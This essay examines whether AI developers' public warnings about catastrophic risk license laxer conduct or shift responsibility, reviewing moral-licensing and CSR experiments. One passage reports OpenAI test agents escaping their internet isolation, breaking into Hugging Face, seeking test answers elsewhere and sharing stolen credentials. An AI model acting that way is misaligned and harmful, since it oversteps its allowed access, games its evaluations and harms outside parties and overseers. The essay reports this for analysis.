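# Moral licensing and responsibility displacement in AI developers' public warnings

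## The warnings, and three accounts of what they do

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Leaders and staff at three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have publicly warned that AI could escape human control or even end human life, while their companies have continued to build and sell it. Two ideas from the social sciences suggest that such warnings might make a company less careful, or make other people less strict with it. *Moral licensing* is the claimed effect in which acting well or appearing good makes worse conduct later more likely or more acceptable. *Responsibility displacement* happens when an actor that contributes to a harm presents the harm, or the duty to prevent it, as someone else's. Warnings might also have the opposite effect by giving outsiders a standard to hold the company to.

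On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's launch, the leaders of three of these companies called for limits within hours of one another. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists the appeals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for frontier AI. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact on human control. None of them announced that they would stop developing AI. Altman and Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described a halt or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wanted the industry to slow down.

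The companies had also taken some action. Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by six weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". These steps are modest compared with the dangers that the same people describe. Umoh wrote in September, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, that at some point a warning has to lead to a decision about what the company will do differently.

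### From 2015 to 2026

Altman's warnings predate OpenAI, which opened in 2015. Earlier that year, while running the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman 2015) that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that such a machine would not need to hate people to wipe them out. It might do so in pursuit of some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. He thought the danger was probably still some way off. In June 2015 he told a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime (Galef 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*).

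The best-known warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, came out on 30 May 2023. It is one sentence, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center, a nonprofit, wanted to make such concerns easier to voice and to show experts who held them how many others did too. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed. Two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also signed, according to a company-by-company record, running to late 2025, by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology. The statement does not specify who should mitigate the risk, so nobody who signed it could later break it. In the same year, Altman went further and asked the US Senate for federal licensing.

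Not every developer joined in. According to the institute's record, Meta's leaders mostly played down extreme risks, and Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, called talk of an existential threat "complete B.S." Alarm also did not rise steadily among those who had raised it. Altman, who had once spoken of "lights out for all of us", wrote in 2025 that living through superintelligence's arrival would feel "impressive but manageable", though OpenAI itself still described the risks as potentially catastrophic that November. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) described 2023 and 2024 as a peak of worry in which some of the least sensible voices rose to the top, and he thought the backlash had been inevitable.

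In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking skill, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that many of the agents were stuck on test problems and, without human direction, looked for the answers elsewhere, sharing login credentials and methods of attack on a message board they had improvised.

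Earlier warnings had mostly concerned systems that did not exist yet, but now a developer was describing what its own models had done. News coverage, such as Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, linked the disclosure to renewed attention to the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI at first saw the intrusion mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company later traced it to models that had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning strategies at odds with what their developers intended. The company called the episode a "warning shot".

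That incident was one of Amodei's two reasons for changing position. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, and he acknowledged that milder incidents had happened at Anthropic too. He explained that he had seen little sense in the 2023 proposals to slow down because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. By autumn, there was wide support inside the industry for *pacing*, deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers had signed an open letter on the subject. Altman agreed with Amodei's September essay within hours, Hassabis and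 Musk backed its direction, and the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House at the end of the month.

### Warnings, commitments and effect sizes

A *public warning* is a statement by a developer, its head or its staff that the technology they build may cause grave harm. The definition excludes people who have quit, because they don't need anyone's permission to continue work they have left. Umoh discusses one such person, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI who accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". His words may still be truer or more useful than a chief executive's.

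A *commitment* is a stated promise to do or refrain from something specific enough that others can check it. This is narrower than everyday usage. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and called this a commitment every company should make. It does not meet the definition because, as Constantin pointed out, their post does not set a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or say what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely also falls short, because outsiders cannot check what Anthropic believes. His September promise to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access does qualify, because the evaluators can say whether they have it.

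Moral licensing comes in two forms, which need different evidence. In *self-licensing*, the actor excuses its own worse conduct, as when an executive who has been frank about the dangers feels entitled to approve a risky release. In *observer licensing*, other people excuse it, as when a legislator goes easier on a company because it has been frank. Both forms assume that a warning counts as a good deed. People might instead see it as a confession, which can make later misconduct look worse because it shows the company knew about the dangers.

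Researchers report the strength of such influences as an *effect size*, usually written *d*: the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. (The standard deviation expresses how widely individual scores scatter around their average.)

d = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose an experimenter tells two groups about the same AI accident, but tells only one of them that the company had warned of the danger. Everyone rates the company's blame from 0 to 100. The group told of the warning averages 50 and the other averages 56, with a standard deviation of 20 in each group. The effect size is d = 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3.

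If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations means that about 62% of people who heard of no warning blame the company more than the average person who heard of one. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. The curves still overlap heavily, so in a random pair with one person from each group, the one who heard of no warning blames the company more only about 58% of the time. An effect of this size could matter across a whole electorate but is useless for predicting what any one voter will think.

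The estimate can also be imprecise. With a hundred people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around *d* = 0.3 runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.58, or from almost no effect to a fairly large one. Some studies instead report *g*, which is *d* with a small correction for bias in small samples.

### Three accounts

On the first account, warnings relieve pressure on the company. When it says that its technology is dangerous, people, possibly including its own leaders, give it credit for candour. That credit softens the response that would otherwise follow, such as criticism, resignations or a binding law.

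The second account concerns who has to act. Warnings about a race tend to name others whose help is needed, such as rival companies, Congress, China and society at large. Umoh noticed that the limits in Amodei's September essay depend on coordination across the industry, and OpenAI's November post leaves it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. If listeners accept that these others must act, the duty to prevent harm shifts away from the company training the model.

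On the third account, warnings build credibility. A leader who has called a technology potentially catastrophic risks their reputation if they don't act accordingly. They can back the warning with a *costly signal*, an act that shows sincerity because an insincere actor would lose too much by copying it. Delaying a profitable model might be one. Outsiders then have reason to believe the company's later statements, including unwelcome ones.

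| Account | The company's later conduct | Public opinion | Legislation | Costly action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings relieve pressure | No safer than that of rivals who stay silent, perhaps worse | People judge the company more leniently | Demand for binding law falls | Rare, and cheap next to the goodwill it earns |
| Warnings move responsibility | Much the same until governments or rivals act | People expect the remedy to come from others | The company asks for laws and cites their absence as a reason to carry on | Depends on matching steps by others |
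| Warnings build credibility | Moves in the direction of the warning and stays there under competition | Trust follows the company's record | The company supports laws that bind itself, even once the details are known | Comes early, and without waiting for rivals |

The first column is the hardest to check. Meta's leaders warned much less than Anthropic's, but the companies differ in so many other ways that a difference in their conduct would be weak evidence of what the warnings did.

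### Why motive does not settle effect

Much of the public argument is about whether the speakers mean what they say, but the more careful critics raise objections that don't depend on the answer. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules shaped to serve the companies they regulate. He argued that it would impose fixed costs that large developers can absorb and small ones cannot. Whether that is true doesn't depend on Amodei's sincerity. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects to letting the industry police itself.

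A sincere warning can license worse conduct, and sincerity may even make self-licensing easier. People who believe their own warning feel they have done right, and according to the theory they draw on that feeling when they later excuse themselves. A cynic, who knows the warning was a performance, has no such feeling to draw on. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that this record validates the overall strategy. Perhaps it does. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but adds that at other times it does not. The thought "we have already given up a good deal" could also be self-licensing, whether at Anthropic or at OpenAI after its costly September pause, and nobody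 can tell from the essay alone whether Amodei is citing good evidence for the strategy or licensing later conduct.

An insincere warning can still constrain the company that issues it, because the speaker does not control what others do with it. If an executive talks about catastrophe only to impress recruits, the recruits still arrive expecting the company to act on it, and some will sign letters or resign if it does not. Legislators can read the words back at a hearing. Amodei describes a similar effect in hiring. He asks new employees who came because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. A rival might then copy it purely to win recruits. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise the practice just to fit in, giving the rival a false idea of how much it matters. Even if both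 the candidates and the rival are insincere, the rival could still put a real safeguard in place, at least for as long as hiring depends on it.

Motive matters again for that last condition, because knowing a company's motive helps predict what it will do when nobody is watching or when keeping its word becomes much more expensive. But it cannot show how a warning has already affected voters, legislators or staff.

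The three accounts can also all be partly true, since they concern different audiences. The same essay might reassure a senator, persuade an engineer to join and leave a competitor unmoved. The first and third accounts partly depend on each other, because people seldom make allowances for a company they think is lying. A survey showing greater trust in developers who warn would therefore fit both. Testing whether that trust falls when the company's conduct gets worse would help to separate them.

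The second account also has a complication, since the company may be right. One developer cannot bind its rivals, and Amodei argues that only a law can make everyone comply. This argument becomes displacement when a company uses it to put off something it could do alone. Anthropic's six-week delay is hard to interpret on its own. It might be a costly signal, a small sacrifice outweighed by the goodwill it earns, or a token step while Anthropic puts off the larger duty until Congress acts. To tell these apart, it helps to know how much Anthropic gave up and what it does next if Congress does not act.

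## Whether a good deed frees people to behave worse

If public warnings make a company's own leaders less careful, the mechanism is probably self-licensing. Psychologists have run more than a hundred experiments on it since 2001. In a typical one, half the participants do, remember or imagine a good deed while the other half do something neutral. Everyone then gets a chance to cheat, to keep money that could go to charity or to express a prejudice. Psychologists call the result licensing if the first group takes that chance more often than the second, and *moral consistency* if less often.

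### Credits and credentials

Researchers have proposed two ways licensing could work. One treats good deeds as savings, or *moral credits*. A good deed raises a person's opinion of their own morality. Once that opinion is higher than they need to feel comfortable, they can do something bad and still think of themselves as decent. They know the act is bad, but they feel their earlier good deeds make up for it. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares credits to the carbon offsets people buy before harming the environment. The purchase makes up for the harm on paper, but the harm is the same. Credits can also run out, after which other people may judge the next lapse more harshly.

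*Moral credentials* change how people interpret the later act. The good deed is evidence of character, and people who accept that evidence will look for an innocent explanation of what comes next. Xiao and colleagues give the example of restaurants that were more likely to turn away a Black couple for breaking the dress code if they had already turned away a White couple for the same reason. The earlier refusal presumably reassured the staff that the later one would look fair. Credentials therefore work only when the later act could have an innocent explanation.

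Suppose an executive has publicly warned about rushed releases and now has to approve a model after shortened tests. An executive relying on moral credits knows that the shortened tests are a lapse but feels that a good record makes up for it. One relying on moral credentials sees no lapse, reasoning that a company so worried about safety would surely test for as long as it needed to. Colleagues may find the second attitude harder to challenge, because the executive doesn't think there is anything to excuse.

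The theories also differ on when licensing should stop. Under the credits theory, it should stop when the later act is plainly wrong and concerns the same subject as the good deed, because the person would then look like a hypocrite. Under the credentials theory, licensing should happen only when both acts concern the same subject, since showing that someone isn't sexist does little to show whether they steal.

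### The hiring experiment

Research on credentials began with Monin and Miller's *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001). In the second of its three studies, Princeton undergraduates read about five applicants for a starting job at a consulting firm and chose one. One applicant had the best grades and a degree from the most prestigious college, and 110 of the 132 students picked that person. This applicant was a White woman for some students, a Black man for others, and a White man for the control group. The other four were always White men. Students in the first two groups could therefore hire a woman or a Black man by choosing the best candidate.

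The students were then given a second hiring problem. Some imagined running a small cement company that needed someone to visit building sites and bargain hard with contractors. Others imagined being the police chief of a rural town, where officers told racist jokes and a Black patrolman had quit within a year. The students rated whether the job suited one gender, or one race, better than the other. Both stories offered a respectable excuse for preferring a man or a White officer, so that preference could reflect either prejudice or practical concerns.

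Students who had been able to pick the woman or the Black man in the first task were more inclined to favour men or White officers in the second. Xiao and colleagues calculated an effect of *d* = 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.79), so the true effect could be anywhere from barely noticeable to large.

Xiao and colleagues repeated the study online with 932 Americans, submitting their plan for peer review before they collected any data. In the police scenario the effect was close to zero (*d* between 0.02 and 0.08, depending on which participants they included). In the cement scenario the effect was reversed, and people who had been offered the outstanding woman were less inclined to say that the second job suited a man (*d* between −0.38 and −0.50).

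Falling prejudice does not explain the failure, because the new control group preferred men for the cement job more strongly than the 2001 control groups did. One of the paper's reviewers suggested that the meaning of the first choice had changed. Students in 2001 may have felt that they were choosing the star despite her being a woman, while Americans in 2023 may have felt that they were choosing her because she was a woman. That is more controversial, and they may then have wanted to show that gender made no difference to them. Xiao and colleagues had no data to test this. If the reviewer is right, whether an act licenses or restrains people can change over time, and findings about hiring would be a poor guide to how people feel after warning about AI.

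### How the average shrank

The first meta-analysis of moral licensing, published in 2015, pooled the results of 91 studies and found an average effect of *d* = 0.31 (Kuper and Bott, 2019, *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*). A second, in 2017, found 0.32. By those figures, licensing was a modest but dependable effect.

Most of the experiments were too small to detect an effect of that size. An approximate formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance:

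n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With *d* = 0.31, a study needs 15.68 ÷ 0.096, or about 163 people per group and 326 in all. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) collected 217 comparisons of this general kind, with a median of 84 people. A study with 84 people split into two equal groups has only about a 30% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

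Small samples distort the published evidence more when journals prefer significant results, a tendency called *publication bias*. With 42 people per group, a difference must reach about 0.43 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.31, every significant result from a study of that size overstates it. If the true effect is zero, a few studies will still pass the threshold by luck, and those are the most likely to be published.

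Kuper and Bott applied two corrections for it to the data behind the 2017 meta-analysis. They first cleaned the data, in which one experiment stood at more than *d* = 3 when the right figure was about 0.5, and were left with 76 independent effects averaging 0.27. One correction draws a line through the results:

effect = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

The standard error measures a study's imprecision, so it is large in small studies. If small studies report bigger effects, the line slopes upwards, which suggests that small studies that found little or no effect are missing. The value b₀, where the standard error is zero, estimates what an extremely large study would find. It was *d* = −0.05, or no licensing. The other correction estimates how likely studies without significant results are to appear in the data, and adjusts the average for the missing ones. That gave *d* = 0.18. Kuper and Bott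 thought −0.05 might be too low and 0.18 too high.

Larger replications have also found a weaker effect or none. A project across many laboratories repeated Monin and Miller's first study, in which people who had rejected crudely sexist statements became more willing to favour a man for a job. It found an effect of *d* = 0.15 among 3,134 participants, compared with 0.87 among men in the original. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014) tested another well-known result, that people who write about their own good traits then give less to charity. It did not find the effect in any of its three attempts, one of which had 940 participants.

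Ferguson and colleagues also noticed that the earlier meta-analyses had included only experiments in which the researchers expected licensing. When they added others with the same basic design, including some in which the researchers expected consistency, the overall average fell to *g* = 0.04. Licensing appeared reliably only when the second act was actively bad, such as cheating, and not when it was a failure to do good, such as giving less to charity. For bad acts the average was 0.25 across 67 comparisons, but it dropped to about zero under both corrections that Kuper and Bott had used.

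Neither the credits theory nor the credentials theory correctly predicted when licensing would occur. Ferguson and colleagues first classed bad acts as blatant and failures to do good as ambiguous. With that classification, they found licensing where the credits theory rules it out, and consistency where the credentials theory predicts licensing. They then re-sorted the bad acts by whether a participant could plausibly claim an innocent motive, and found no reliable effect under either theory's conditions. This is a weak test because ambiguity is hard to judge from a written description of an experiment, but it supported neither theory.

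*Moral Licensing* is the most direct check on the published record, an audit by Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, who were doctoral students and their teachers. They drew studies at random from the licensing literature, kept those that could run online, and repeated them with two and a half times as many people as the originals. Of the 25 findings, 73% had originally shown licensing. In the replications, two (8%) did, one of them only marginally significant, while 20% showed consistency and 72% showed no effect. The original studies had a median chance of only about 11% of detecting effects as small as those in the replications.

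A general tendency to behave worse after a good deed is therefore either very weak or absent. Licensing may still occur under particular conditions but disappear from the results when researchers average across all of them. The two conditions that matter most for public warnings are whether anyone is watching and how much the person gave up to do the good deed.

### Being watched

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, suspected that moral licensing happens mainly in front of others. Building a good reputation takes more effort than keeping one, so someone who has just made a good impression can ease off a little without losing it. Someone who is alone has no impression to protect. On this view, the effect faded from the literature partly because psychologists moved their experiments from laboratories to the internet.

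They registered this prediction in advance and gathered 155 effects from 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. Two coders independently rated how much participants were observed on a three-point scale, and their ratings agreed almost perfectly. An experiment counted as unobserved if people took part online or alone in a laboratory. It counted as partly observed if others were in the room but not looking at the answers, as in a classroom. It counted as explicitly observed if participants gave their answers directly to the experimenter or otherwise knew that someone would see them. The coders had too little information to classify 35 studies.

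| Observation | Effects | People | Average *g* | After correction for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Partial | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Explicit | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

An effect of 0.51 would be larger than most in this field. The researchers calculated that the results from explicitly observed experiments were about nine times as likely if licensing exists under those conditions as if it does not. By the usual conventions, that is moderate evidence for licensing. A cruder comparison gave a similar result. Before any correction, the effect averaged 0.30 in experiments done in person and 0.09 in those done online.

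These figures come from a correlation across studies, not from randomly assigning participants to be observed or unobserved, so the observed experiments may differ from the rest in other ways that matter. For example, the table shows that the explicitly observed experiments had about 50 people per effect, while the unobserved ones had about 220. With 25 people in a group, only a difference of about 0.57 or more reaches significance, so if significant results were more likely to be published, small published studies could average 0.65 even if the real effect were much smaller. Rotella and colleagues reply, fairly, that these 11 effects agree well with one another and show only weak signs of publication bias, but such bias is hard to detect with so few effects. The corrected estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.79. The researchers did not rate the quality of the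 studies, and they say that only large experiments designed for the purpose could show that observation causes the difference.

Other evidence on this point is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues ran their replications entirely online, where Rotella and colleagues would expect licensing to vanish, so the audit does not count against Rotella and colleagues' explanation. Xiao and colleagues also worked online, but they point out that a missing audience cannot easily explain why they found nothing in one scenario and a clear reversal in the other. They also found that credentials made no more difference to participants who said they cared a great deal about their reputation, though this question measured personality rather than the effect of being watched. In their third study, Monin and Miller found licensing even when the audience did not know about the participant's earlier good behaviour. Reputation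 alone cannot easily explain that result, because those listeners had no reason to be lenient.

If Rotella and colleagues are right, people who behave worse after a good deed are relying on others to judge them leniently. Self-licensing would then depend on observer licensing, or at least on people's belief in it, and those who expected close scrutiny would have less reason to behave worse.

### Consistency, and what a good deed costs

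Well before the first licensing studies, psychologists had evidence that one good deed leads to another. Much of it comes from the *foot-in-the-door* technique, in which a researcher makes a small request and then a larger one. In a 1979 study, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. Across 37 comparisons of this kind, Ferguson and colleagues found an average effect of *g* = −0.44, where a negative value means that people acted consistently with their first good deed. The usual explanation is self-perception, in which people see themselves helping, conclude that they are helpful, and keep helping.

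Self-perception and moral credentials theories both assume that people take a good deed as evidence of their own character. Self-perception theory predicts that they will then act consistently with that character, while moral credentials theory predicts that they will feel freer to behave worse. Gneezy, Imas and colleagues (2012), in *Paying to Be Nice*, proposed that the outcome depends on whether the deed involved a sacrifice. Someone who gives up money or time for others learns something about themselves and acts accordingly. People learn very little about themselves from a deed that requires no sacrifice, so their later behaviour is less likely to be consistent and may even get worse. The researchers reported support from a laboratory experiment and a large field experiment. According to *Altruism begets altruism*, people randomly assigned to make a costly donation in the laboratory behaved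 better afterwards.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison across studies, because people who choose to make sacrifices may simply be more generous to begin with. The wider literature gives the idea less support. Ferguson and colleagues used the type of good deed as a rough stand-in for the sacrifice involved. On average, deeds that participants performed led to consistency (−0.16) and deeds they only imagined led to licensing (0.17), as Gneezy and colleagues would expect. But other features of the experiments could explain most of this difference. For example, the foot-in-the-door studies all used real deeds. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for such features. In Rotella and colleagues' collection of licensing experiments, performed and imagined deeds had nearly the same effect, 0.26 and 0.24 before correction. Neither comparison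 measures sacrifice directly, since signing a petition is a real deed that requires almost none. The claim that making a sacrifice leads people to keep behaving well is plausible and has some experimental support, but is far from settled.

Altman gave up little by signing the 2023 statement about extinction, whereas Anthropic lost six weeks in a race with other companies by delaying training. If sacrifice affects later behavior as Gneezy and colleagues suggest, the delay should make the people who approved it more cautious next time, and the signature should have a much weaker effect.

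### A cheap warning in public

A chief executive who warns about AI has a very large audience and often sacrifices little personally. The evidence on observation and sacrifice suggests that licensing is most likely under these conditions. Warnings also tend to come with good intentions, and Rotella and colleagues found a fairly large average effect (*g* = 0.53) in experiments where people had only said they meant to do something good. However, that figure rests on five effects and was not separately corrected for publication bias. It is reasonable to suspect licensing after a public warning, but the experiments are too weak to justify assuming it in any particular case.

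Rotella and colleagues expect people with a good reputation to become slightly less careful, but not to do anything that would make them look like hypocrites. In an AI company, that might mean shorter testing, a vaguer safety report or a generous reading of an internal threshold. Moral licensing would be much less likely to lead to an open breach of a published commitment. If one happened, competition or money would be a better first guess at the cause.

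The order of events can also mislead, because people who plan to do something questionable may seek moral credentials first. In *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (Merritt, Effron and colleagues, 2012), participants who were told they would soon do something that might look racist, such as declining to hire a Black applicant, tried to establish that they were not racist. If a company issues a grave warning shortly before a risky release, the warning may have made the release easier to approve, or the company may have already planned the release and issued the warning to prepare for it.

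Most of the experiments are also very different from a company's decisions, because they record small acts by individuals, such as a donation, a rating or a few dollars gained by cheating. Ferguson and colleagues left out studies of households and organisations, and studies that measured the later behaviour in a separate session, so their averages describe what individuals do in a single sitting. A decision to release a model takes months and involves many people, some of whom never joined in the warning and may disagree with it. Field experiments in firms come closer to these conditions.

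The largest gap in this research is that psychologists have seldom asked people to warn others about harm from their own work and then recorded whether they carried on with it. The licensing experiments begin with a clearly good deed, such as helping someone or rejecting a prejudiced remark. A warning about one's own product is also partly a confession, which may affect later behavior differently. In a second meta-analysis, of 132 comparisons with 14,443 people, Ferguson and colleagues found that after performing, remembering or imagining something bad, people tended to make up for it with good deeds (average *g* = 0.27), but there was no reliable change in how often they did further bad things. If executives experience their warnings as confessions, the same pattern would lead them to spend more on safety research while continuing to release models much as before.

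## Whether social responsibility makes companies behave worse

A company has no self-image to protect, so licensing can affect its conduct only through people or procedures. The chief executive is the most obvious person to be affected, but staff might be too. In My Startup World's *New Research Predicts CEOs Most Likely to Engage in Unethical Behaviour*, the management researcher Margaret Ormiston suggests that employees who identify strongly with their leaders may treat the company's good works as permission to take less care. A review committee that thinks of its company as the responsible one may also ask fewer questions, and once the shorter review becomes standard, it continues whether or not anyone feels virtuous. The Rotterdam School of Management summarises a related idea about charities, that an organisation's moral goodness leads to misconduct through moral justification, moral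 superiority or moral naivety.

In a company, one person may earn the moral credit while another faces the temptation. Moral licensing is already weak in the laboratory, and in that case it could easily disappear.

Most research on moral licensing in companies is about *corporate social responsibility* (CSR), the things companies do for society beyond what the law requires, such as giving to charity. A public warning about AI also presents the company as responsible, though it usually costs less than a donation.

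### Two experiments with hired workers

The best evidence is about employees, because researchers can hire people and randomly choose what to tell them about their employer. Two teams did this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and got opposite results.

For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021), List and Momeni hired workers to transcribe images. They paid part of the wage in advance to make cheating tempting, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire*. Workers could cheat by keeping the money without finishing the job, or by reporting images as unreadable to avoid transcribing them. Some workers also read that the firm would donate to UNICEF education programmes.

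The donation made cheating more common. The published version of *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* reports a 24% increase among more than 1,500 workers, while a 2017 draft reported 20% among more than 3,000. These are relative increases, so if 25 in 100 workers cheated without the message, a 24% rise would bring the number to 31. The quality of the work that workers completed hardly changed.

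In *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, Burbano and Chiles (2018) hired 697 people to make five market research calls for a fictional eyewear company. Half learned that the company gave a pair of glasses to a child in need for every pair it sold. The others learned that customers got a second pair free. Half of each group also signed a pledge to report their calls honestly.

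The researchers secretly owned all five phone numbers and made sure nobody answered, so an honest worker would leave five voicemails. Each worker's script contained a different extension number, which let the researchers match voicemails to workers. They also offered 25 cents for every completed survey, knowing that any claim to have completed one would be false.

More than 60% of workers misreported something, and on average they claimed 2.5 voicemails that they had not left. Compared with workers who got neither the charitable message nor the pledge, those who got only the message falsely claimed 0.65 fewer voicemails, and those who got only the pledge falsely claimed 0.54 fewer. Combining the two added little. Neither the message nor the pledge reduced false claims for the survey bonus, which required workers to invent a stranger's answers.

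Burbano and Chiles then ran a larger, preregistered experiment with 3,907 workers, reported in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (2022). Workers had to fill in the contact forms of five websites, which the researchers again secretly owned, and could earn bonuses for phoning the websites' owners. Some read that the employer gave 5% of its profits to the community and the environment, some read that it valued honesty and fairness, and some read neither. Half of each group also learned that the employer would check 5% of jobs.

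| Message about the employer | Shirked, no mention of checks | Shirked, told of checks | False bonus claim, no mention of checks | False bonus claim, told of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 19.8% | 10.7% | 6.9% |
| Honesty and fairness | 20.4% | 17.7% | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Community and environment | 18.8% | 18.5% | 8.7% | 6.0% |

When checks were not mentioned, the rate of shirking was 3.2 percentage points lower among workers who received the community message, and the rate of false claims was 2 points lower. Neither difference is statistically significant on its own. Both become clearer when the researchers adjust for workers' characteristics, but they also adjust for how long each person took to do the job. Shirking shortens that time, so this can distort the estimate. The table therefore provides modest evidence that CSR improved behaviour and no evidence that it made behaviour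 worse.

### Why the results differ

Burbano and Chiles think the effect depends on who gets the credit. List and Momeni's main results were significant only when the message said the donation was "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". Those workers could feel that they had personally done some good. In the eyewear and website experiments, the employer was the one doing good, and workers may have felt worse about cheating it.

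Another of their findings fits this explanation. In the 2022 experiment, people who said they volunteered and gave to charity more often were 3 points more likely to shirk and 4 points more likely to claim a false bonus. Cheats might have exaggerated their good works to feel better about themselves, so Burbano and Chiles surveyed the same people again four months later under another employer's name. The pattern held among the 1,956 who replied, though they could not rule out that people who lie to employers also lie in surveys. The argument about wording also has a statistical weakness, because finding a significant effect under one wording and an insignificant one under another does not prove that the wordings had different effects.

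Resentment could also explain List and Momeni's result without licensing. Their message described the donation as a percentage of the wage bill, so workers may have thought the money should have gone to them. In a further test, cheating rose by 25% when the donation replaced 5% of the wage and by 53% when it replaced 29%. Cheating should rise in this way if a bigger good deed gives a bigger licence, but also if people dislike losing pay.

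Workers may also doubt the employer's motives. Cassar and Meier found that charitable incentives backfired when the employer used them to get more work, especially among people who did not care about the cause and saw the donation only as a sign of what the firm was like. In their experiment, as Chicago Booth describes it, about 3,000 temporary workers wrote advertising slogans. When the employer offered no donation, 61% completed an optional second set, compared with 52% when it made one. The share fell further when the donation depended on the extra work.

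Burbano and Chiles found a similar split when they asked roughly 200 full-time employees to imagine the eyewear job. On average, the charitable message made no difference to willingness to misreport. It was associated with less willingness among people who agreed that the employer was "doing good" and more among those who disagreed. But people gave their opinion of the employer only after saying whether they would misreport, so some may have criticized the company to justify their answer.

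Telling an AI company's engineers that they personally make the world safer by working there resembles the wording that increased cheating, but a chief executive's warning on the company's behalf is closer to Burbano and Chiles's messages, provided that staff believe it. Many AI staff also chose their employer partly for its mission, whereas Burbano and Chiles's workers learned about their employer's values only after starting. List and other colleagues found that this choice matters. When they advertised data-entry work as helping underprivileged children, 26% more people showed interest, and those who took the job worked faster and for longer.

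These experiments offer limited evidence about AI safety because they all measured conduct towards the employer, and Burbano and Chiles deliberately left out misconduct that helps the employer. An engineer who omits an awkward test result from a safety report may be helping the company at the public's expense. Loyalty seems to have made workers in the experiments more honest with their employer, but it could make that engineer less honest with people outside the company.

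### Large companies and their chief executives

Researchers cannot randomly assign social responsibility to large corporations, so they have to compare companies that chose their own conduct. In the best-known study of this kind, *License to Ill* (2013), Ormiston and Wong predicted that companies with a record of social responsibility would later behave more irresponsibly because their leaders had built up moral credits.

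According to *License to Ill*, a university news release about the research (Nealon, 2013), Ormiston and Wong began with the 2002 Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue. They kept the 49 whose chief executives had been covered in at least ten press articles of about a thousand words. They then tracked responsible and irresponsible conduct separately over time. Responsible conduct meant good works beyond legal requirements, such as charitable giving and flexible hours for employees. Irresponsible conduct meant actions that harmed employees, customers, communities or others with a stake in the company. Separate measures matter because a company can do a great deal of both, which a combined score would hide.

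Companies that had done more good works later did more harm, with roughly one harmful action for every five good ones. The link was stronger where the chief executive tried to project a moral image. If the link is causal, it is troubling for AI companies, whose leaders write long public essays about their responsibilities.

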